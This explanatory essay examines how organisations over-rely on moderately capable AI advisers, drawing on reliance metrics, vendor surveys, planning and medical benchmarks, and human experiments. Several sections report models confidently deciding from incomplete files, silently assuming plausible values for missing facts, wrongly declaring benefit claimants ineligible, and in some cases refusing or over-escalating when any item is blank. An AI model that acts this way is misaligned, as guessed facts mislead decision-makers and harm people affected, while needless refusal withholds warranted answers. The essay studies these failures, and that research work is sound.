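# Over-reliance on moderately capable AI advisers in organisational decisions, and why bad inputs are recognised late

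## What is over-reliance on an AI adviser, and how common is it?

Over-reliance on an AI adviser means accepting its wrong advice when one's own judgement, or a feasible check, would have done better. The adviser is any AI system that analyses a question or recommends an action while a person or committee formally decides. Under-reliance is the opposite error of rejecting correct advice. Both ideas predate chatbots. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) recounts that Parasuraman and Riley separated the "misuse" of automation from its "disuse" in 1997. Large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, have widened the problem because one system now answers questions on almost any subject with the same fluency.

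Reliance is a behaviour, whereas trust is an attitude. A finance director may distrust a forecasting tool but still use its figure because there is no time to produce another before the board meeting.

### A shop-closure decision

In an invented example, a retailer with 120 shops wants to close fifteen. An analyst uploads each shop's rent, wages, lease dates and two years of sales, and asks an AI adviser which ones to shut. The sales figures come from the tills, so they omit orders that customers pay for online and collect in a shop, which the retailer books to its web division. The adviser ranks the shops by profit, allows for the cost of ending leases early and recommends fifteen closures, with a clear paragraph on each. The arithmetic is right and the board approves the list. Two quarters later, online sales have dropped in the districts that lost a shop, because many customers there had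 ordered online only when they could collect nearby. The loss appears in the web division's accounts, where nobody was looking for the effects of shop closures.

Three faults can lead to a loss like this one, and each needs a different remedy. First, an adviser can reason wrongly from good inputs. If the file had been complete but the adviser had subtracted the rent twice, the remedy would have been a better model. Second, an adviser can reason soundly from bad inputs, as this one did. A better model that trusted the same file would have recommended much the same closures. Third, the people who decide can fail to check either the reasoning or the inputs. One question to the manager in charge of collections would have exposed the gap in the file, and the board's failure to ask it was over-reliance. The gap itself is a separate fault that would have existed whoever did the analysis.

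### How researchers measure reliance

Psychologists study advice-taking with the judge-advisor system. Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, describe its three stages: a person makes a first judgement alone, sees the advice, and then makes a final judgement. Researchers need the first judgement to separate the effect of the advice from what the person would have done anyway.

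When a decision has two options and a person's first judgement differs from the advice, one of them is right. The person can then keep their judgement or switch to the advice, so four outcomes are possible. Schemmer and colleagues (2023) proposed this scheme in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, and the labels below follow von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*. The last column applies the scheme to a director who at first wants to keep a shop open.

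| First judgement | Advice | Final judgement | Outcome | The director and the shop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct self-reliance | Keeps a shop worth keeping, against the advice |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Closes a shop worth keeping, on the advice |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct AI reliance | Closes a failing shop, on the advice |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Incorrect self-reliance | Keeps a failing shop, against the advice |

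The table gives two rates. Relative AI reliance is correct AI reliance as a share of all cases in which the advice was right and the first judgement wrong. Relative self-reliance is correct self-reliance as a share of all cases in which the advice was wrong and the first judgement right. A director who follows every recommendation scores 1 on relative AI reliance and 0 on relative self-reliance, which is why researchers report the two separately. The scheme fits yes-or-no choices best, because with a list of fifteen shops, the board's draft and the adviser's can both be wrong in different places.

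If the director already meant to close the shop and the adviser recommends closing it, the closure reveals nothing about reliance, because it would have happened without the advice. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, build this into their definition. For them the level of reliance is a conditional probability:

Pr(final decision = advice, given that advice ≠ first judgement)

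*Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* (2024) went further and withheld advice that agreed with the participant's choice. In its trial run with ten students, nobody had changed a decision after receiving advice that agreed with it.

Agreement can still do harm that these measures miss. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier research in which agreeing with an AI system's conclusion made people scrutinise its reasoning less. A board that already wanted to close the fifteen shops may take the adviser's list as a reason to stop checking, and so not find the missing orders. If a board reads the recommendation before forming any view, its reliance is just as hard to measure, because there is no first judgement to compare with its final decision.

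Researchers also disagree about what counts as over-reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found three definitions in use. Suppose the director wrongly wants to close a shop, the adviser wrongly agrees, and the shop closes. Ten of the studies use a definition that counts this as over-reliance. Ten use a scheme from Schemmer and colleagues that leaves the case out, and two use one that calls it "detrimental reliance". The same behaviour can therefore produce a higher rate of over-reliance in one paper than in another.

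### Why a bad result is not proof

*In Search of Verifiability* (2023) argues that reliance should be graded by the decision-maker's strategy, not by the outcome. Deferring to an adviser is appropriate when its expected performance on the task is better than the person's own, even if a particular answer turns out wrong. Under outcome grading, a board that took wrong advice would count as having over-relied. The paper argues against this because the verdict depends on a fact that the board did not have at the time.

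Guo and colleagues point out that grading by outcome produces a contradiction. In many experiments, people with an AI adviser do worse than the AI system alone, which suggests they should have followed it more. Yet when researchers sort the errors in some of those experiments, most of the loss comes from accepting wrong recommendations, which suggests they should have followed it less. Separating how often people follow advice from which advice they follow resolves the contradiction.

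Suppose a director and an adviser disagree about 100 shops, and the adviser is right about 70 and the director about 30. If nothing distinguishes the good recommendations from the bad, the director does best to follow all 100. The director would then accept 30 wrong recommendations without over-relying on the adviser.

Now suppose that 20 of the recommendations rest on sales files more than six months old, that the date is on the first page, and that the adviser is right about only 4 of those 20 shops. A director who reads the dates rejects those 20 recommendations, follows the other 80, and decides correctly on 82 shops. A director who follows all 100 gets 70 right and over-relies in Guo and colleagues' sense, because he or she follows more often than a rational decision-maker with the same information would. A director who follows 80 at random has the right level of reliance but gets 62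 right on average, fewer than the director who follows all 100.

Guo and colleagues call the 12 correct decisions that the blind follower loses "reliance loss", and the 20 that the random follower loses "discrimination loss". They divide each loss by the largest gain that the person and adviser together could achieve over the better of the two alone. In this example, that gain is also 12 decisions.

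Real experiments show the same split. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding written explanations to the advice raised the share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants did not get better at spotting errors. They correctly overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance. The explanations made people follow the adviser somewhat more in general, which raises the share of appropriate decisions when the adviser is usually right.

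By the strategy standard, the retailer's board did over-rely, because the check was easy and its result would have changed the decision. If the collection orders had been in a partner company's system that nobody could open before the leases came up for renewal, the same closures might have been a reasonable bet that failed, even with the same loss.

### What "moderately capable" means

A moderately capable adviser is right often enough on a task that people trust it, but wrong often enough that unchecked use does real harm. Whether a system fits this description depends on the task and the inputs. The retailer's adviser might be excellent at ranking shops from a complete file, poor at ranking them from a file with only till data, and excellent at drafting letters to landlords. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that general-purpose models can foster an "illusion of universal competence", a phrase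 they take from Messeri and Crockett, which hides this unevenness from users.

*Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026) tested how inputs affect the reliability of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with tools such as a search engine). The agents received a tool's output in two wordings, only one of which disclosed what the output left out. With the disclosure, they made far fewer claims that went beyond the evidence, in every group of test cases except those about where information came from. In one case without the disclosure, a search returned 20 documents from 1920, and the agent reported that the archive held exactly 20. A second AI system, assigned to check the answer, approved it. In most cases the checkers reversed their verdicts once they saw the fuller wording. The models were the same throughout, so the change in reliability came from a line of text in the input.

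The task can also change after a system is built. Von Felten and colleagues give the example of a screening tool trained on patients from a dengue outbreak. Used later, when colds and influenza are far more common, it may diagnose dengue too often, even though the software has not changed.

Better models make fewer reasoning errors, but they do not supply facts missing from the file, such as the collection orders. A strong model might suspect the gap and ask about it, though how often models do so is an empirical question. A frontier model that lacks the decisive fact and does not ask is, for that decision, a moderately capable adviser at best. Organisations will probably also give better models harder decisions, for which complete information is rarer.

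### How common it is

The most often quoted figures come from surveys by companies with products to sell. Confluent's *UK bosses can't make decisions without AI* reports that 62% of UK business leaders use AI to make the majority of their decisions, 70% second-guess their own judgement when it conflicts with an AI recommendation, and 46% rely more on AI than on colleagues' advice. Confluent sells software that moves live business data between systems. For its 2026 report, it commissioned the research agency 3Gem to survey 200 owners, chief executives and other senior leaders in the second half of 2025.

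The 62% figure is less solid than it sounds. Confluent's web page for the research, *Quick Thinking 2.0*, omits "the majority" and reports that the same 62% use AI "to make their decisions", while 59% still frequently rely on gut instinct. Another Confluent press release, with the same agency, dates and sample size, is headlined *Three in five businesses rely on 'gut feel' for strategic decision-making*. The two headlines are compatible, since a leader can do both. But "using AI to make a decision" could mean anything from asking for a summary to obeying a recommendation, and only uses close to obeying a recommendation are relevant to over-reliance.

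GWI, which sells consumer survey data, published research in November 2026. ITPro's *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs* reports that 56% of the UK business leaders in the research had made a major decision based on an AI-generated insight that later proved wrong or misleading. Two-thirds had unknowingly acted on out-of-date data or insights. Only 29% said they verify AI outputs "most of the time", and 36% cross-check them with a different AI tool. ITPro does not give the sample size or method.

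Each sponsor's diagnosis fits the product it sells. Confluent found that 91% of leaders would feel more confident in AI that ran on real-time data, and that 67% plan to invest in data streaming. GWI's chief executive recommends fresh, representative evidence from real people. Paligo's *AI errors hitting business finances and delaying projects globally* (2026) quotes the company's chief executive as saying that most AI errors are "content problems"; Paligo sells systems for managing the content that corporate AI draws on. Any of them may be right about the cause. But a company that profits from alarm about bad data has reason to ask questions that produce alarming answers, and a loosely worded question can easily steer executives' recollections.

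The results also vary widely. La Fosse's *New survey shows business leaders are the biggest AI risk to organisations* reports that 93% of top executives said they had made decisions on AI outputs generated from inaccurate data, while GWI found that 56% admitted something similar. GWI puts the share reporting financial losses from such errors at 26%. Paligo, which surveyed 411 business leaders in several countries, puts the share reporting direct financial loss or revenue impact over twelve months at 14%. Differences in questions and samples explain some of the spread, so it is unwise to quote any one number as the rate. Adoption figures also differ. GWI describes AI as an everyday tool for 81% of UK business leaders, but the UK government's *AI Adoption Research*, with 2025 data weighted to represent businesses by size and sector, found that about one business in six used AI at all. The first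 figure counts leaders and the second counts businesses, and adoption has had time to grow, but a gap that large suggests that the commercial samples lean towards heavy users.

None of these surveys measures over-reliance as defined above. GWI's 56% is a share of leaders, so an executive who regrets one decision in 500 counts as much as one who regrets half of them. The figure also doesn't show what the leaders would have decided without the AI system, or whether a feasible check would have caught the error.

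Ibrahim and colleagues used the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures. They had three language models label 1,339 incidents from 2015 to 2025 and counted a case as over-reliance only when all three agreed. The number of such cases rose as AI use spread, and they made up a sustained share of all incidents. But the database includes only failures that someone noticed and reported, and it doesn't count decisions that went well. Laboratory experiments record people's initial judgements and have known right answers, but 20 of the 22 that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used novices, and seven used a simulated adviser, so their error rates may not apply to a board that knows its own shops.

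The surveys may understate the problem in one respect, because respondents can report only the errors they have found. If GWI had questioned the retailer's directors in the first quarter after the closures, they could all honestly have answered no.

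## Do AI advisers notice when facts are missing?

AI advisers often don't notice when facts are missing, and when they do, they tend to recommend something anyway. The retailer's adviser could have asked how the company books online orders that customers collect in its shops, or declined to rank the shops until someone supplied the figures. Researchers call either response abstention. In 2026 several groups measured how often AI systems abstain when they should. The results ranged from very poor to fairly good, depending largely on how visible the gap was and what instructions the system had.

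### Confidence and sufficiency

Calibration is the match between an adviser's confidence and how often its answers are right. Whether the adviser has enough facts to support any answer is a separate question, and *Learning When Not to Decide* (Afane, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) argues that it comes first.

A case from Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, makes the difference plain. A college must decide whether to give extra support to a student who may drop out. Unnecessary support costs 100 and a dropout that the college failed to prevent costs 1,000. If p is the probability that the student drops out, offering support wastes 100 × (1 − p) on average, and doing nothing costs 1,000 × p. The two are equal at

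p* = 100 / (100 + 1,000) ≈ 0.09

so the college should step in whenever the risk is above about 9%. Now delete the cost of unnecessary support. The threshold disappears, and even a perfectly calibrated estimate of the student's risk no longer settles what to do.

A missing fact does not always block a decision. Doctors use the CHADS2 score to judge the risk of stroke in patients with an irregular heartbeat. It gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or more, and two points for an earlier stroke. A total of two or more means high risk. A patient with an earlier stroke is therefore at high risk even if the rest of the form is blank. But if a patient has high blood pressure and none of the other factors except possibly diabetes, the total could be one or two, so nobody can classify that patient yet. *ClinDet-Bench* (Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues,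 2026) treats a case as decidable if the lowest and highest totals that the known facts allow fall on the same side of the threshold, and as undecidable otherwise.

An adviser can therefore err by deciding the second patient's case too early, or by refusing to decide the first patient's because some boxes are empty.

### What a missing fact is worth

In most business decisions, dozens of facts are missing but only a few of them matter. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to measure which ones do. Its benchmark, Ask2Decide, appeared in November 2026 and has 43 planning tasks in routing, scheduling, staffing and similar work.

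In each task, an AI agent receives a short request and a set of records. An operator, either a person or another AI model, has facts about the day that the records lack. Some are unwritten rules, such as the number of crates a van can hold. Others are accidents, late news, system updates or clerical errors, such as records that still list a nurse as qualified after the nurse's certificate has lapsed. The agent can question the operator and run an optimisation solver before it submits a plan. If the operator rejects the plan, the agent may revise it twice. A separate program with all the facts scores every plan.

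The score is a loss between 0 and 1. Write θ for the true state of affairs, f(x; θ) for the cost of plan x, and z(θ) for the lowest cost that any workable plan could achieve. Then

loss(x; θ) = 1 if plan x is unworkable, and otherwise the smaller of 1 and (f(x; θ) − z(θ)) / |z(θ)|

A loss of 0.2 means that the plan costs 20% more than the best one. (Where the aim is profit, the signs change.)

The value of a missing fact h follows from the loss. An agent that has not asked about h could be in either of two situations, one where h holds and one where it does not, and has to commit to a single plan. The best it can do is to choose the plan whose worse case is least bad:

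regret(h) = the minimum, over all plans x, of max{ loss(x; θ without h), loss(x; θ with h) }

Decision theorists call this minimax regret. If one plan is best in both situations, the regret is zero and asking about h cannot improve the decision.

One of the tasks is to choose a blend of candy, and the records lack the true prices of glucose syrup and maltose. The best possible profit today is $2,800. If glucose syrup cost what the records show and everything else stayed the same, the best profit would be $3,250, or $450 more. The same blend is best at either price, so both losses in the formula are 0 and so is the regret. Asking for the true price would have revealed the lower profit but would not have improved the decision. At the recorded price of maltose, the best profit would be $5,110, but the true price changes which blend is best. The safest single blend falls 9.3% short of the best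 profit in its worse case, so the regret is 0.093, or at most about $260 at today's prices. No blend could have avoided the rest of the $2,310 difference in profit.

The value of a fact also depends on what else the agent has learned. In a task about door-to-door rides, a 25-minute limit on journeys has a regret of 0 for an agent that has only the records, and 0.141 for one that has every other hidden fact. For the retailer, the figure for collection orders would have had no value at a shop far above the cut-off for closure, because no plausible figure could put that shop on the closure list. At a shop near the cut-off, knowing the figure could have kept the shop open.

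Tang and colleagues also included decoys, which are facts that resemble the important one but don't change the best plan. If the important fact is that vehicle 1 will return early, the operator may also hold a similar note about vehicle 2 as a decoy. An agent that works out what its plan depends on should ask about vehicle 1 more often than vehicle 2.

### How the agents did

Tang and colleagues tested GPT-6.1 Sol and three faster, cheaper "Flash" models (GLM-5.3 Flash, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Gemini 3.8 Flash). When the opening message included all the facts, between 5% and 28% of the models' first plans were unworkable. When they had to ask for the facts, 58% to 98% were unworkable. GPT-6.1 Sol did best when it had to ask, but its average loss was still 0.60, compared with 0.03 when it had all the facts.

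The agents' questions uncovered relevant facts only slightly more often than decoys. GLM-5.3 Flash asked almost no questions. Before submitting a first plan, the other three had learned 39% to 52% of the relevant facts and 32% to 41% of the decoys. On 17 of the largest tasks, this difference disappeared. GPT-6.1 Sol asked about 11 questions per task there and learned 37% of the relevant facts and 39% of the decoys.

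Other studies have found the same weakness in different kinds of work. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) instructed an agent to ask the user ten questions before writing a database query. On average, 4.8 of the questions concerned real ambiguities, 2.9 concerned points that made no difference, and 1.8 were questions the user could not answer. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave models logic problems with two facts missing. The models underestimated the number of missing facts about four times as often as they overestimated it, and none identified exactly the right pair in more than 40% of problems.

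Rejection helped the planning agents a good deal. After up to two revisions, average losses fell to between 0.42 and 0.62. Even GLM-5.3 Flash improved from 0.98 to 0.62, because a rejection is a clue that something in the records is wrong. A board that closes shops gets no such clue, because nobody with all the facts checks its list on the day, and it cannot reverse a closure once it has given up the lease. The agents' first plans are therefore the relevant comparison for decisions of this kind.

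People were also less forthcoming than simulated users. In 79 sessions with 19 human operators, 43% of the operators' replies to a wrong plan left out the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7% for an AI operator with an ordinary prompt. For their main results, Tang and colleagues used an AI operator that they had tuned to behave more like the people.

The benchmark is harsher than an office in some ways. The operator answers only questions about a specific object, so an agent that asks "any other constraints?" gets no useful answer, whereas a real depot manager would probably mention the broken-down truck. Tang and colleagues also chose the hidden facts so that plans made from the records alone would usually fail. The 58% to 98% range is therefore not an estimate of how often business plans go wrong. The comparison between the two conditions is more informative, because the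 same models handled the same problems competently once they had the facts. Three of the four models are the cheaper Flash versions, and each model ran each task only once per condition.

### When the right answer is to wait

A planner eventually has to produce a plan, but in benefits offices it is often correct not to decide yet. Suppose a worker in Colorado quits after a pay cut from $35 to $25 an hour and claims unemployment insurance. State guidance tells the official to consider, among other things, whether the employer cut everyone's pay or only this person's. If the file omits that, the official has to find out before deciding. Deciding too early has done serious damage in this field. Afane and colleagues recount that an automated system in Michigan falsely accused more than 20,000 residents of fraud.

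Afane and colleagues, at Stanford, worked with the Colorado Department of Labor and Employment and used its training materials to write 250 questions. They withheld one to four facts needed for a decision in 56% of the questions. They gave four AI systems the same statutes and official guidance, and counted "inconclusive" as the right answer whenever a necessary fact was missing.

The systems were right 84% to 90% of the time when files were complete, but averaged only 15% when files were incomplete. Cases missing a single fact were the hardest to spot. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and NotebookLM, Google's document-analysis tool, each caught only 7% of them, while GPT 5.2 caught 70% of the cases that lacked four facts. Sonnet 4.5 declared the claimant ineligible in 68% of the incomplete cases, although none of them contained a disqualifying fact.

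Some of this is due to the prompt, which called for a "clear determination" in one paragraph and did not mention that "inconclusive" was an option. The 15% therefore measures what these systems do by default when someone asks for a verdict. That is a fair test of ordinary use, since a manager who asks which shops to close seldom adds that "I can't tell" would be an acceptable answer.

Afane and colleagues then gave three of the systems detailed instructions, which included answering "inconclusive" when critical facts were missing and naming those facts. The table shows the share of correct answers before and after these instructions.

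| System | Complete files, plain prompt | Incomplete files, plain prompt | Complete files, with instructions | Incomplete files, with instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84% | 8% | 90% | 44% |
| Gemini 3 | 90% | 15% | 88% | 65% |
| GPT 5.2 | 85% | 30% | 68% | 90% |

GPT 5.2 over-corrected, catching nearly all the gaps but now failing on almost a third of the complete files. Accuracy on complete files fell little for Gemini 3 and not at all for Sonnet 4.5, though Sonnet still missed more than half of the gaps. The over-correction was worse when Afane and colleagues gave GPT 5.2 gap-finding instructions alongside five prompting methods that were more elaborate. Accuracy rose to between 84% and 96% on incomplete files and fell to between 50% and 74% on complete ones.

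The researchers' own method, SPEC, checks for missing facts in a separate step before deciding a case. It first retrieves the relevant passages of law and guidance. One AI agent turns these into a checklist of facts that the decision requires, without assessing the case. A second marks each item as satisfied, with a quotation from the file, or as unaddressed, and notes whether an unaddressed item could change the outcome. A third reviews the work of both agents and can overrule them. The system decides the case only if no critical gap remains. Otherwise it answers "inconclusive" and lists what the official needs to find out.

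SPEC was right on 89% of complete files and 89% of incomplete ones. It ran on Sonnet 4.5, the same model that caught 44% of the gaps with written instructions alone, so the gain came from the procedure. Accuracy on incomplete files dropped to 75% when one agent did all three jobs in a single pass, and to 70% with separate agents but no independent reviewer.

These figures come from the people who designed both the method and the test. They made the incomplete files by cleanly removing facts from complete ones, whereas real files are more often vague or contradictory. SPEC also requires more computing than a single prompt, and it needs a source for its checklist, such as Colorado's manual, which lists what each type of claim requires.

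### Plausible guesses

A model that can apply the rules to a complete file can still wrongly decide an incomplete one. Watanabe and colleagues have the most direct evidence. They tested eight models on 16 medical scoring systems like CHADS2, using only the systems each model had already explained correctly, so ignorance of the rules cannot account for the errors. With complete information, the models were right at least 93% of the time. When missing items made a case undecidable, accuracy under a plain prompt ranged from 11% for GPT-5.2 to 64% for Llama 4 Maverick. Asking GPT-5.2 to reason step by step raised its accuracy to 57%.

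A physician then reviewed 125 wrong answers for which the models had written out their reasoning. In 102 of them, the model had assumed a plausible value for the missing item, typically by treating a condition as absent because the notes did not mention it. In another 18, the model was overcautious and treated any gap as a reason to give no verdict or to choose the more severe category.

The retailer's adviser made the more common mistake when it ranked the shops as if there were no collection orders. It needed to check whether any possible figure for those orders, even an unlikely one, could change the ranking. Watanabe and colleagues suggest that training models to predict the most likely next words makes them more likely to assume plausible values and less likely to make this check. Their explanation is reasonable, but their experiment did not test it.

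Stern warnings also had mixed effects. One prompt said that mistakes would have terrible consequences and that the models should answer "unable to determine" if unsure. Compared with step-by-step reasoning alone, it raised Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy from 73% to 86% on undecidable cases, but lowered it from 81% to 62% on decidable cases with missing items. Accuracy on undecidable cases did not improve when Watanabe and colleagues had the models check their own answers and kept only the answers that passed.

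Guesses of this kind can be very hard for a reader to detect. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied deep research agents, which search for documents and write long reports with citations. The researchers removed details such as the time period or the precise technical term from users' requests. Most often the agents gave no sign that anything was missing. When they did, they usually stated an assumption and went ahead. Their search terms came less from the request and more from what the model had learned in training, and the reports met the original need less well. The citations still supported the claims about as often as before, so checking them would not have shown a manager that the report answered a slightly different question.

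Models seem to detect more gaps and ambiguities than they act on. When Huang and colleagues asked models how many facts a problem lacked, the models answered "none" for fewer than 1% of the incomplete problems. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) cites research by Su and Cardie in which models often flagged an ambiguity when asked about it but otherwise answered as though it were not there. This fits the success of SPEC, in which one agent's only task is to look for gaps. It also suggests the simple precaution of asking an adviser which facts are missing before asking for a recommendation. But the models in Huang and colleagues' experiment were poor at naming the right facts, so a long list of gaps may still omit a fact the decision depends on.

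### A more favourable medical test

A July 2026 test of newer models found much lower failure rates. For *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) deleted the second half of the user's last message in 50 health conversations and recorded how often each model still gave a confident, definitive answer. The rate was 6% for Claude Opus 4.8, 14% for GPT-5.5, 16% for Grok 4.3 and 28% for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

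Those rates depend on which model does the grading. GPT-5.5 was the judge, so it graded its own answers as well as the other models'. When Afrasyab used only judges from the other three companies, GPT-5.5's rate of unwarranted confidence rose from 14% to 30%, and it fell from second place to third. Some of the change arose because GPT-5.5 graded every model leniently, and 50 conversations are too few to be sure how much it favoured its own answers. When Afrasyab pooled all four judges' verdicts, Claude Opus 4.8 ranked best and Gemini 3.5 Flash worst, and leaving out any one judge did not change that.

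Two independent clinicians, who read 50 of the answers without seeing which model had written them, were stricter overall than the four AI judges. One clinician accepted 52% as suitably cautious and considered the rest overconfident, while the other accepted 70%. The AI judges accepted between 66% and 84% of the same answers. The clinicians disagreed on about a quarter of the answers, and Afrasyab suggests that both may have had a defensible policy. One doctor may want to clarify before advising, and another may prefer to give conditional advice straight away.

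The deletions were also crude. Of 33 shortened messages that Afrasyab inspected, 24 broke off in the middle of a word, 14 were still answerable, and seven were rewriting or administrative tasks where caution was not relevant. A message that stops mid-word is obviously incomplete, whereas a spreadsheet without a column for collection orders is not. The standard was also easier to meet than Colorado's. A model passed if it expressed suitable uncertainty or asked a question, even if it then gave advice, whereas the unemployment systems had to withhold a verdict. The difference between the failure rates, 85% on incomplete files and 6% to 28% on shortened messages, therefore cannot be used to measure progress.

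The same paper includes a multiple-choice test that could be scored without a judge. Afrasyab removed the description of the patient, added an option stating that there was not enough information, and told the models to choose it where appropriate. The models still picked a specific medical answer on 10% to 20% of the questions.

### Training for the skill

Prompts can only draw on abilities that a model already has, and some researchers have tried to train models to ask for missing facts. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) found that models given only prompting either asked for clarification every time or asked questions too vague to recover the missing fact. They propose a training method that rewards a model separately for asking at the right time and for asking a useful question.

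Yamin and colleagues, whose October 2026 paper supplied the student example, trained six small models with 2 to 12 billion parameters. In half of the test cases, they withheld one or both of the costs that set the threshold. They replaced each missing cost with an irrelevant sentence of the same length, such as one about how long the intervention takes, so that the length of the text would not reveal the omission. Before training, with a plain prompt, the models correctly reported which cost was missing, if any, in 11% to 43% of cases. After training on worked examples, the range was 85% to 99.7%. The test cases included subject areas and wordings that did not appear in the training examples.

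After the training, the models recognised undecidable cases, but as a side effect they chose the wrong action, given their own stated probabilities, in 12% to 27% of the complete ones. Yamin and colleagues dealt with this by dividing the work between two models, much as SPEC does. The first checks whether the costs are given and passes complete cases to the second, which decides. This arrangement gave the best results for five of the six models, with 88% to 99% of cases right from start to finish.

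The experiment is good evidence that the failure is not built into language models, but weaker evidence about how they would handle board papers. Every decision was a choice between two actions, the only thing that could be missing was one of two costs, and the models chose from four labels that covered every possibility. Yamin and colleagues also did not train any frontier models.

### What better models have and have not fixed

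Better models now mostly reason well when they have all the facts, at least on problems of moderate size. On the 24 smaller tasks in Ask2Decide, GPT-6.1 Sol's loss was zero to two decimal places when it had every fact. There is also some progress in finding missing facts. On the easiest tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol asked better questions than its rivals, and its loss with facts missing was 0.18, compared with 0.40 to 0.89 for the others. This progress did not extend to the large tasks, where its loss rose from 0.07 with all the facts to 0.88 without them.

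More capable models are not reliably better at declining to answer when facts are missing. *Abstain-R1* (2026) found that neither larger size nor stronger reasoning consistently made models better at declining unanswerable questions, and that a 3-billion-parameter model trained for this task matched or beat much larger ones. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) compared models trained to reason at length with instruction-following versions of the same models. The reasoning models tended to be worse at abstaining, and they wrote at least as much on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones. An organisation that upgrades to a model with better reasoning scores should not assume it will ask for missing data more often.

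An adviser that abstains well solves only part of the retailer's problem. A complete file with a false figure has no gap to notice, and an abstention helps only if someone then finds the missing fact. The most successful methods so far also start from a known list of what a decision requires. Colorado's officials had one in their manual, and Yamin and colleagues had one by design, but no manual lists the facts needed to decide whether to close a shop. A checklist based on the retailer's own file would catch a blank rent figure, but it would catch the missing collection orders only if someone who knew about them had listed them, or if the model inferred that customers may use a shop without paying at its till.

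## Why do people accept advice that is wrong?

When an adviser guesses at a missing fact, the guess does harm only if somebody acts on it. Experiments point to three reasons why people do. A ready answer replaces their own thinking, fluent detail makes them more confident, and a stated rationale leads them to rely less on their own knowledge that the adviser lacks. All three could affect a board like the retailer's at once. But the evidence for each comes from different people doing different tasks, and only some of them were managers.

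### A ready answer replaces thinking

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 1,372 people reasoning puzzles in which the obvious answer is wrong. In a typical puzzle of this type, a notebook and a pen cost $11 together, and the notebook costs $10 more than the pen. The pen costs 50 cents, but the obvious answer is $1, which would make the difference only $9.

In the first of three experiments, 121 participants worked on puzzles alone and 238 could consult a chatbot. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or the obvious but wrong one, at random, with a short explanation. Participants with access to the chatbot opened the chat on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed correct advice 92.7% of the time and wrong advice 79.8% of the time.

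People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with access to the chatbot solved 71.0% when it was set to give correct advice, a gain of 25 percentage points, and 31.5% when it was set to give wrong advice, a loss of 14 points. The chatbot results include puzzles on which the participant never opened the chat, so the effect on people who read the advice was probably larger.

The 79.8% figure overstates the effect of the advice. People working alone got more than half of the puzzles wrong, presumably often by giving the same obvious answer as the chatbot. Shaw and Nave did not record participants' answers before they saw the advice, so they cannot tell which mistakes it caused. The 14-point drop in accuracy is the better measure because it comes from comparing randomly assigned groups. Access to a faulty adviser reduced the number of correct answers by nearly a third.

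Shaw and Nave call it "cognitive surrender" when a person adopts the system's answer with little scrutiny instead of working one out. They contrast this with cognitive offloading, in which a person hands over part of a task but keeps control of the reasoning, as when using a calculator. Their data cannot fully separate the two, because they count a case as surrender whenever someone consults the chatbot and gives its wrong answer, which would include a person who thought hard and made the same mistake.

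The participants' deference may have been reasonable by the strategy standard, because chatbots usually solve puzzles like these and nobody had warned participants that this one would be wrong half the time. Shaw and Nave agree that surrender is not always irrational. But anyone could have checked these answers in a few seconds by subtracting $1 from $10, so accepting a wrong one was still over-reliance.

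### Time pressure, payment and feedback

The second experiment limited some participants to 30 seconds per puzzle. The limit cut the share of puzzles that people solved alone from 47% to 33%. Among those who consulted the chatbot at least twice, it cut accuracy from 80% to 71% when the advice was right, and from 20% to 12% when it was wrong. People followed wrong advice about as often with the limit (72% of the time) as without it (75%). The limit seems to have done harm mostly by leaving people less time to find the right answer after they doubted the chatbot's. A manager in a hurry therefore has good reason to consult an adviser that is usually right, but is less likely to find the right answer when the adviser is wrong.

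In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was right. They rejected wrong advice 42% of the time, compared with 20% for the others. They also followed correct advice slightly more often (92% against 88%), so they had become better at telling good advice from bad, not just more suspicious. The table shows the share of puzzles that participants solved.

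| Condition | Working alone | Chatbot set to be right | Chatbot set to be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No payment or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Payment and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

Payment and feedback made people try harder and improved every figure, but they did not reduce the harm from wrong advice. Compared with working alone, wrong advice lowered results by 12 points for participants who had neither payment nor feedback, and by 19 points for those who had both. This difference could be chance, since each participant solved only one puzzle alone.

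Shaw and Nave did not test payment and feedback separately. This matters to organisations because they can easily reward good decisions but can rarely tell managers within seconds whether a decision was good. The retailer's board, for example, waited two quarters for any feedback.

### Fewer people say "I don't know"

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) did vary payment alone. Their paper, *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants were asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could decline any question. The researchers chose a model that got these questions wrong almost every time, so deferring to it would rarely give participants a correct answer.

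In the first experiment, people without the AI system declined to answer 36% of the questions, compared with 6% for people who could consult it. In a replication with prepared wrong answers, the shares were 44% and 3%. The effect was just as strong when the advice appeared automatically, as it does in many search engines and office programs.

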